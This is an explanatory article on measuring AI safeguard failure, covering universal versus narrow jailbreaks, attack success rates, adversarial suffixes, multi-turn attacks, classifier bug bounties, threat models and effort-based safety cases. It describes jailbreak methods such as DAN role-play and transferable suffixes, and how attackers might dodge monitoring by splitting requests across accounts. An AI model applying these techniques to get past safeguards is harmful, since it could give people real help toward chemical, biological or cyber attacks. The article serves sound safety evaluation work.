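# Universal and narrow jailbreaks as the measure of AI safeguard failure

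## What a safeguard is and what it means for one to fail

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with serious harm. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer a user's written request (the prompt) with text or computer code. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and part of what they learn would help someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's network. Developers therefore try to make their models refuse to give such help. Some users look for jailbreaks, or bypasses, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

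No developer has yet shown a safeguard that stops every jailbreak. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently build one. Model testers, and the governments that decide whether a model may stay on the market, therefore need a rule for telling an ordinary flaw from a failure, but they disagree about what the rule should be.

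### The layers around a model

Developers layer several safeguards so that if a request gets past one, another can stop it. Engineers call this defence in depth.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it declines certain requests. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) lists some of what Claude is meant to learn at this stage: declining to help with illegal activity, recognising attempts to write malicious code, and telling a frank discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to do harm. On its own, this training is fairly weak against people who try hard to get around it. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the model blocked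 only 14% of them.

A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Anthropic starts from a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content (for example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not). Claude then writes many sample prompts and answers for each kind, and the classifiers are trained on them. The classifiers reduced the share of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

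Classifiers also block harmless requests, and a developer has to decide how many of these false alarms its customers will tolerate. In the 2025 test, refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38%, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the system needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cyber-attack abilities that it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

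Offline monitoring happens after the conversation. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then reviews the summaries for a whole account together, which can reveal misuse that no single message shows. Its staff can then warn the user, close the account or retrain a classifier. For Fable 5, the company also began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data, partly to study jailbreaks.

Access limits determine who can send prompts to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and, on the same day, gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, distinguishes three kinds of safeguard in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards act on people who can already reach the model, access safeguards keep people from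 reaching it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new jailbreaks appear.

With this many layers, "failure" is ambiguous. A user who fools the classifiers has beaten one layer, but the developer may still notice the next day and shut the account. Tests can leave out this later response. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week in February 2025, it left the classifiers unchanged throughout, which made the task easier than it would be for real attackers. Anthropic pointed out that in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers in response.

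### Broad and narrow jailbreaks

The best-known early jailbreak is a role-play prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which ChatGPT users passed around in 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in public datasets, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks. The first DAN prompt in their collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later, and the original family stopped spreading after October, perhaps because developers kept patching against it.

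DAN stood out for its breadth, meaning the share or variety of harmful requests on which one technique works. A user could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses DAN as his example of a universal jailbreak in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), since it worked on questions about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

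Shen and colleagues also measured how well such prompts worked by trying 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families five times each on 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's rules forbade. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, the average prompt got a real answer 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. These figures soon became outdated. On the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The 13 categories also included political lobbying and legal advice alongside malware, so a high average success rate is not the same as a high rate of dangerous help.

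A narrow jailbreak works on one harmful request or a few closely related ones. Anthropic distinguishes an even milder case, in which the user gets the model to do a task inside the safety margin, meaning one that the classifiers block out of caution although it is very unlikely to do harm. Jailbreaks vary in breadth, and researchers set different thresholds for calling one "universal."

### What an evaluator can count

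The least demanding way to measure safeguard failure is to try some techniques on a fixed list of harmful requests, called a query set, and look for any success at all. One success is easy to find and shows a developer where a hole is. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single successful example proves a weakness exists without establishing how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. When the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that every system the Institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a standard of no successes would fail them all. A test that all models fail cannot rank them, though it could still be the right test if a single answer is all an attacker needs.

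The attack success rate measures safeguard failure as a proportion instead of a yes or no. It is the share of attempts, or of attempted requests, that get past the safeguards, and the two versions can differ greatly. The common form that Nguyen and colleagues analyse counts requests. The tester sends each of n requests up to K times, and a grader marks every answer as harmful or not. A request counts as a success if at least one of its answers is marked harmful, and the rate is the number of successful requests divided by n.

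The measured success rate depends heavily on both K, the number of attempts, and the grader. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, even though the technique is no better. Nguyen and colleagues tried one family of attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. A grader that only looked for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They caution that disagreement between graders does not by itself establish which one is wrong, and they had no independent human labels to settle it, but in this case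 the higher figure plainly included many useless answers.

Whether a safeguard fails also depends on the form of the conversation. Cisco's security researchers tested 15 commercial models, first with single prompts and then with attackers who could adapt over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports some of the results. The attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell to about 8%, the lowest multi-turn rate of all.

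Even a well-measured success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A rate of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts means about 440 successes. Those could come from hundreds of different tricks that each work on a single prompt, or from a few techniques that work every time. The rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker would much prefer the second.

That is why testers also count in a third way, by checking whether one technique works across the whole query set. For its classifier tests, Anthropic wrote a list of forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single approach drew detailed answers to all of them. Other testers set a lower threshold, such as the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

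The choice of standard can decide whether people call the same system broken or sound. In Anthropic's public trial of February 2025, which set eight questions on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the first question and four got past the last. The company judged that one of those four had a universal jailbreak. The system therefore failed against 339 people if any success counts, but against only one, after five days, if the jailbreak must be universal. The choice had larger consequences in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported bypass that Anthropic considered narrow.

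### Red-teaming, uplift and threat models

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. The work may be done by a developer's own staff, outside firms, government institutes, or members of the public who collect a reward (a bug bounty) for each flaw they report. The AI Security Institute treats red-teaming as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside running existing sets of prompts through the safeguards and attacking them automatically with other AI systems. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and how much a failure to find one shows depends on the effort put into the search. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two of the four models it attacked in July 2026, but it described the result as a floor and did not claim that those two models are secure.

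A successful jailbreak may also give the attacker nothing of value. Uplift is what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with other available tools. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. Doing the same today would give no uplift, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, so counting successful jailbreaks does not measure danger.

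Whether uplift matters depends on who is getting it and for what purpose. A threat model is an explicit account of who would misuse the model, for what, and by which steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes threat modelling in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as an iterative process that underlies its members' tests of dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute asks developers to specify which threat actors they have in mind when they state what a safeguard must do. The threat model affects what to count, because a novice who wants guidance through every stage of a long project needs many good answers in a row, whereas a skilled intruder may lack only one piece.

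Debate about safeguard failure centres on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, because one person or a small group could do very large damage in these areas. The AI Security Institute says it concentrates on them because of the possible scale of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every developer in the Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs further safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them. The developers' assessments typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

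Anthropic explains in its account of Fable 5's classifiers that cyber misuse is particularly hard to block because the same skills often serve defence and attack. A security team scanning its company's code for flaws is asking the model for the same thing as a criminal scanning that code. Anthropic therefore lets Fable 5 help with flaws that other widely available models can find, though the safety margin still catches many such requests. It tries to block the discovery of flaws that those models can't find. So in this domain, even whether an answer counts as harmful can depend on uplift.

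One position, close to Anthropic's, is that a safeguard works as long as nobody has a universal jailbreak, because serious misuse requires reliable help with many requests and a narrow jailbreak gives an attacker too little. The other position is that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk domains are dangerous in themselves, as a 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues, and that several of them, or several harmless-looking sub-questions, can together do as much damage as a universal jailbreak.

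## What "universal" means in machine learning and in safety policy

The two sides of this argument don't always mean the same thing by "universal". The word came into AI safety from research on image recognition, where it had an exact numerical definition.

### One change for many images

By the mid-2010s researchers knew that an alteration to a photograph too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it, but the attacker had to compute a new alteration for every photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single alteration would work on nearly all photographs. Their target was an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, rather than one of the classifiers that guard a language model.

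Let x be an image picked at random from all natural images, k(x) the label the network gives it, and v the alteration, a fixed pattern of small changes to the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call v universal if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The limit ξ keeps the pattern faint. The probability condition requires the same pattern to change the network's label on at least a share 1 − δ of images. With δ at 0.2, a pattern that fails on one image in five still counts as universal.

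They built the pattern from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others to check that it worked beyond the images used to build it. When no pixel could change by more than 10, on a scale where an image's largest values are around 250, the pattern fooled six well-known networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new images. For one network, GoogLeNet, a pattern built from just 500 images still worked on more than 30% of the new ones, even though those 500 images could cover at most half of the benchmark's 1,000 categories.

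Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each pattern on the networks it wasn't built for. They called the patterns "doubly universal" because they often worked there too, but the effect was much weaker. For example, GoogLeNet's pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of images and the other five networks on 39% to 46%. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), "universal" properly refers to images, not models, and a more exact term would include the two parameters. The longer term never caught on, and later writers used "universal" without saying how often the attack had to work.

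### From images to prompts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for triggers, short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer when added to any input from a dataset. The search looked for the trigger that did best on average over the dataset, with no threshold like 1 − δ.

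One target was a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word made it label 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first as contradictions. For pairs that really were contradictory, the words the search found lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. So each trigger was universal over a particular kind of input, and the result depended on which inputs the researchers included.

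Wallace and colleagues also explained why an attacker would want a universal trigger. Someone with skill and access to the model's internals has to find it only once, and then anyone can copy and use it without that access. DAN spread among ChatGPT users through this kind of copying four years later.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the method against refusal training. Their program searched for a single suffix, a string of characters that would make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The search used 25 requests. On 100 new ones, the suffix worked 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models. Zou and colleagues called the attack universal because it worked on requests outside the search.

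Zou and colleagues then tested suffixes developed on open models against commercial models, using 388 requests. The success rates they highlighted were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Those figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked on it. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, far from universal by the standard of the image research. They also counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, whether or not the answer was useful.

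In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how well adversarial suffixes transfer between 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. They counted transfer as consistent only if a suffix worked on most of the other models, and they found no consistent transfer. On three of the models, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The weak results were mostly on models trained on preferences between good and bad answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to break, and most suffixes also worked on them with new requests from five other test sets.

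Meade and colleagues reproduced some of Zou and colleagues' results and wrote that their own findings did not contradict them. They objected to the belief that a suffix found on one model will also jailbreak others. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), drops "universal" from the title and changes "not universal" in the abstract to "not consistently transferable". The new wording is clearer because their experiments had found suffixes that worked on many requests but few models.

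### Four kinds of breadth

A jailbreak can work across many requests, harm domains, models or formats, and breadth in one of these doesn't guarantee breadth in the others.

Most safety researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works across requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak can also be universal across harm domains, meaning that it works in unrelated areas, as DAN did. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would have to spend $24 to find a jailbreak for cyber requests on xAI's Grok 4.5, and $58 to find one that worked in every domain it tested. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on how the tester defines a domain. A technique that works on every chemical question and no nuclear one is universal if the domain is chemical weapons, but not if the domain is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, as in Anthropic's 2025 prize test.

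Breadth across models, the subject of the dispute between Zou and Meade, is not part of the definitions that developers and testers now use, which concern one guarded system at a time. Readers who come from the research literature can easily miss this. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic described the reported bypass of Fable 5 as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The software developer Simon Willison quoted the statement on his blog, and a few days later he wondered there whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks in Zou and colleagues' paper. Anthropic's phrase doesn't settle that question, because it refers to how many requests one technique works on, and a suffix borrowed from another model could be narrow or universal in that sense.

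Formats are the ways of using a model: a single question, a conversation over many turns, or an agent task, in which the model uses tools to work through a long job by itself. CNAS treats format as a separate property called depth and uses "universality" only for requests and domains. This separation is sensible because extending a jailbreak from one format to another takes extra work. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours but needed days to extend it to agent tasks.

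### Breadth as a share of a query set

Anthropic's 2025 paper on classifiers formally defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. One formula can express both the share of queries and the quality of the answers.

Take a query set of n requests, q₁ to qₙ. For a technique t, let s(t, q) equal 1 if t draws a good enough answer to request q, and 0 if it doesn't. The breadth of t is

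U(t) = [s(t, q₁) + s(t, q₂) + … + s(t, qₙ)] / n

and t counts as universal if U(t) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold that the tester has chosen. This has the same form as the probability condition for images, with harmful requests in place of pictures and θ in place of 1 − δ. The size limit ξ has dropped out because a jailbreak doesn't have to be invisible to anybody.

Anthropic judges a jailbroken answer by comparing it with what the same model writes without safeguards. A language model lists the key points in the unguarded answers and checks how many appear in the jailbroken one. To qualify for prize money in the 2025 test, an answer had to score at least half the unguarded model's average. Anthropic also applied a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's. Under the first standard, nine of the 113 submitted reports had passing answers to more than six of the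 ten questions. Under the stricter one, no report had more than five.

A quality condition is useful because a prompt that gets past the safeguards often makes the model worse at the task. In January 2026, Anthropic measured this by applying two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. A technique could therefore get a reply to every request in the query set and still leave the attacker with poor information. Scoring answers against a list of points is an imperfect remedy. Some participants in the 2025 test collected points by drawing out very long answers, and Anthropic believes that many answers with fairly high scores were much less helpful than an unguarded model's.

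Applying the formula also requires an agreed definition of "one technique." For images this was easy, because v was the same pattern of pixels every time. Zou and colleagues were nearly as strict, adding an identical suffix to each unaltered user request. But people who write jailbreaks by hand adjust them as they go. In Anthropic's public trial of February 2025, one of the four people who got past all eight questions had to rework the jailbreak considerably for some questions and feed in parts of the answer to pass the last. Anthropic judged that jailbreak borderline universal.

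If a tester counts several techniques together, the relevant number is the share of requests on which at least one of them works. This pooled share is never smaller than the breadth of the best single technique and can be much larger. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 is a pooled share. Anthropic also calculated one for the 2025 test by combining all of each participant's reports. The best participant then had answers to six of the ten questions at similar detail, while no single report had covered a majority.

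The result also depends on the query set. In the 2025 test, the most resistant question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. If θ is 1, the result can depend on the hardest question alone. Even with a short list, a strict threshold can exclude a technique that works on most requests. If a technique works on 90% of all the requests in a domain, which most people would call a vast majority, the chance that it works on all ten requests picked at random is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This figure is only a guide because testers don't pick at random, and Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

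### The thresholds in use

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* calls a jailbreak universal if it works on "a range of unseen harmful questions", meaning questions not used to develop it. CNAS gives three levels instead of a threshold. The table compares these definitions with FAR.AI's rule and the several versions Anthropic has used. Its third column shows how many requests out of ten a technique would have to get a model to answer.

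| Source | Share of requests | Out of ten | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 definition | "the vast majority" in one domain | no figure | highly detailed and specific |
| Anthropic, 2025 main result | "most target queries" | 6 | similar detail to an unguarded model |
| Anthropic, 2025 prize test | all ten | 10 | half the unguarded model's score |
| Anthropic, January 2026 definition | "a majority of target queries" in one domain | 6 | none stated |
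| Anthropic, January 2026 tests | all eight | 10 | half the unguarded model's score |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | a range of unseen questions | no figure | none in the definition |
| CNAS, June 2026 | one prompt, many in a domain, or many across several domains | no figure | a separate rating |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | more than three quarters in one domain | 8 | none stated in the announcement |

A technique that draws half-detailed answers to six of ten questions about chemical weapons is a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's 2026 definition but not by FAR.AI's rule, which requires eight. If it drew such answers to nine questions, it would meet FAR.AI's rule and arguably Anthropic's "vast majority", but it would still fail the prize test. The participant would still have been paid something, because Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered.

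The January 2026 paper itself uses more than one standard for "universal". Anthropic attributes the "majority" wording to its 2025 paper, although the formal definition there was "vast majority". In its tests, Anthropic uses "high-risk vulnerability" for an attack that draws answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail, and "universal" for one that draws answers to all eight. Taken literally, the paper's own definition would make every high-risk vulnerability universal, which would raise the number of universal jailbreaks on the older of the systems tested from four to 13. The paper's main claim, that no attack on the newest system drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, uses an even stricter standard. CNAS reported this as "zero universal jailbreaks" without mentioning the standard.

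UK AISI's condition comes from the machine-learning tradition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and Zou both tested on material that the search had not used. Anthropic's prize test has no such condition. Participants worked directly on the ten questions and could submit once more after learning which answers had passed. A jailbreak fitted closely to those ten could win the full prize and then fail on an eleventh, in which case UK AISI would not call it universal. Conversely, a technique that works on half of a large set of new questions covers "a range" of them but would almost certainly miss at least one of Anthropic's ten. The two rules agree on at least one real case, because Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack in UK AISI's paper would have met the standard of Anthropic's bug bounty.

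CNAS's levels rank techniques in yet another order. Suppose a jailbreak works on a third of hacking requests, a third of biology requests and a third of explosives requests. It belongs to CNAS's highest level because it elicits dangerous answers to many prompts across several domains, but FAR.AI would not call it universal in any of the three. A jailbreak that works on every biology request and nothing else would be universal for FAR.AI and Anthropic but only at CNAS's middle level, although it would clearly be more useful than the first to an attacker who wants a biological weapon.

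Only CNAS's scheme includes format, as part of depth. Under the other rules, a technique can qualify as universal by working on single questions alone. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had tested a chatbot with preset questions and that it was still unclear how the classifiers would hold up in other settings. A query set works well for testing chatbots but is harder to apply to agent tasks, because the harmful part may be spread over dozens of steps and the tester has to decide whether each step or the whole job counts as one request.

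## The argument that serious misuse needs reliable access

Testers set different thresholds for "universal", but they all assume that breadth makes a jailbreak more dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that universal jailbreaks "pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm". The company made the full argument a few months earlier in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

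### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic's safety levels are tiers of protection that become stricter as its models gain dangerous abilities. Level 3 (ASL-3) applies when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or when the company can't rule this out. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required the safeguards on such a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it.

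Anthropic had to decide what that phrase meant. It found no solid statistics for calculating the risk of an AI-assisted attack, so it set no numerical target. It took the standard to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected two stricter readings as too burdensome for what they would achieve. One would have required the safeguards to cover unlikely paths too, and the other would have required them to work every time.

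Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio about the most likely path for a weapons project and drew on an expert workshop. It concluded that the project would take weeks to months, and that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance, involving dozens of queries". Someone whose jailbreak works on only one question gets stuck at the next, so Anthropic worries most about what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks". These work across the questions in the domain and keep the model's answers detailed and correct. In Anthropic's view, the more a jailbreak has of each property, the more uplift it gives.

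Anthropic also chose the criterion because, when it wrote its policy, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, even without skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic still considers such jailbreaks the most important threat, and it estimated that with its new safeguards they would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It thought it less likely that someone would find or buy a secret universal jailbreak, abuse a vetted customer's exemption from the classifiers, or steal the model. It also considered it unlikely that someone would get significant help without doing any of this, for example by asking questions about harmless-looking topics, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts.

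Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in its reasoning about time, because a novice might get a good plan out of the model in a short session and then carry it out over months without further help. The company had no confident view on how likely this was. It "provisionally" left such short interactions out of its main analysis, and it says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

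### How policies word the requirement

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The aim is to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The recommendation is for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will, and plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, the policy recommends protections that would make even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

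Neither recommendation uses the word "universal", although "reliably" and "sustainably" reflect the same belief that an attacker needs help for weeks. The wording matters in practice because someone who could find a new narrow jailbreak whenever the old one stopped working would have reliable and sustained access without a universal one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to show that it has dealt with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. It can do this by showing that users can't get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitors will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The framework's suggested measurements include how much red-teamers achieve for the resources they use and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. It has no test of how broadly a jailbreak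 works. Under this wording, a narrow jailbreak is a failure if it opens a plausible route to severe harm and nothing else closes that route.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes how it judges whether its layers of protection are sufficient in combination, and says it has begun to use safety cases.

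### A safety case built on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to help with serious harm from cases based on the controls around a capable model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer. It is the most explicit version of the argument that serious misuse needs reliable access, and it sets no threshold for universality.

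The developer's experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and with any wording. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got the model to fulfil after each hour spent trying to get past the safeguards. The resulting curve shows how much time an attacker must spend to get a given number of answers.

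Clymer and colleagues convert this time into risk. Suppose a person with an unguarded model makes Q harmful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time that the safeguards cost over those r requests. They assume that the guarded person makes the same progress, only later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time. If 30 requests take 30 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, then the attacker has the same chance after 90 days that they would otherwise have had after 30. The added risk for a year is

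U = a × D × ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p_none is the chance of success without the model, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The safeguards work if most people would give up before the 90 days are over.

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak spends a lot of time once, and E(r) then stays flat however many answers they want. With narrow jailbreaks, E(r) keeps rising because each new kind of request takes more time. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that it gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. They use it as the worst case for testing how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the estimated risk took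 three months to pass the limit, which was enough time for a developer who responds within one month. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the three-month figure depends on the numbers they chose.

### The premises

The argument for counting only universal jailbreaks rests on six claims about the attacker and the defences:

1. The attacker needs help with many steps.
2. The safeguards block those steps.
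3. Each narrow jailbreak takes effort to find.
4. The developer notices failed attempts.
5. A novice can't fill the gaps alone.
6. No other source supplies the missing answers.

Outsiders can't check how many steps a weapons project needs, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal. Its report does describe one relevant experiment, which gave 24 people with a technical education but no biology background up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. A third of them had only internet search, a third also had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a jailbreak found by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, while the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

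Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak badly damaged the model's answers, but warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. With eight people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The unguarded group's success weakens the claim that the help must last for weeks, because those participants had only two days. The result is still compatible with a need for many answers, since 16 hours leaves room for dozens of questions and a written plan is far from a weapon. But if a novice can ask most of the useful questions in two days, patching a jailbreak on the third day comes too late to prevent the damage.

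Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by assumption. In their hypothetical example, experts advise the developer that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, because the rest of the day is spent on other work. This is plausible for laboratory work, where one result determines the next question, but less so for planning.

A step in an attack counts as an obstacle only if the safeguards block it. Before release, Anthropic ran its classifiers on material from an earlier trial in which people had planned an attack, and the classifiers blocked all of it. They also blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public set about hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% in VCT, a virology test. Anthropic did not aim for 100% because both sets leave out the most dangerous questions for safety reasons. These results suggest that the classifiers cover the expected path well, but they can't show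 how much of a project an attacker could complete with questions that the classifiers allow, which is the subject of research on decomposition.

The best evidence on effort comes from the four people who answered all eight questions in the public trial of February 2025. Anthropic estimates that each spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work on the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. This supports the claim that getting new answers takes a lot of work. It also suggests that reusing a "universal" jailbreak still takes work, so the contrast with narrow jailbreaks is less sharp than the argument assumes.

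A developer can make old jailbreak techniques stop working. Anthropic had a model write variations on known jailbreaks and trained its classifiers on them, and the success rate of later attacks by the same pool of red-teamers fell from 11% to 0.53%. It could build the new classifier in under an hour, though deploying it might take days. But Anthropic used larger classifiers in the public trial than in the released system and tolerated more false alarms, so 33 hours may overstate the effort needed to jailbreak the released system.

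An attacker loses only time on failed attempts unless the developer notices them and bans the account. Clymer and colleagues therefore account for bans separately. Their red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A different team works out how long a banned person would need to get a new account despite identity checks.

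Monitoring is harder in practice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can spread their requests across several accounts, and that a developer may struggle to tell abuse from legitimate research. A wide safety margin like Fable 5's adds to the difficulty because it makes each blocked request weaker evidence against the sender. The developer then needs more blocked requests before it can fairly close the account.

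The argument concerns novices, but definitions of a novice vary slightly. Clymer and colleagues mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve developers, quotes OpenAI's definition as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", while the Emirati company G42 refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. A trained biologist would need the model's help with fewer steps. Several of the policies also cover experts who want to make something new, and a narrow jailbreak that answers one hard question could help them a great deal.

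An attacker can get some of the answers elsewhere, although the argument assumes there is no other source. The developers' definitions of uplift allow for this, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic with the tools available in 2023. None of these baselines matches what an attacker can use today, which includes other companies' models. Anthropic noted in 2025 that public universal jailbreaks existed for most models without classifiers like its own. If a weaker model answers 27 of the 30 questions that a stronger model blocks, the attacker needs to jailbreak the stronger model for only three, and if other sources answer all 30, jailbreaking it adds nothing.

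### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose each failed attempt to get past the safeguards carries an independent 0.5% chance that the developer bans the attacker, so the chance of making m failed attempts without a ban is 0.995^m. Suppose also that finding a universal jailbreak takes 200 failed attempts, while finding a narrow one, which covers a single blocked step, takes 20.

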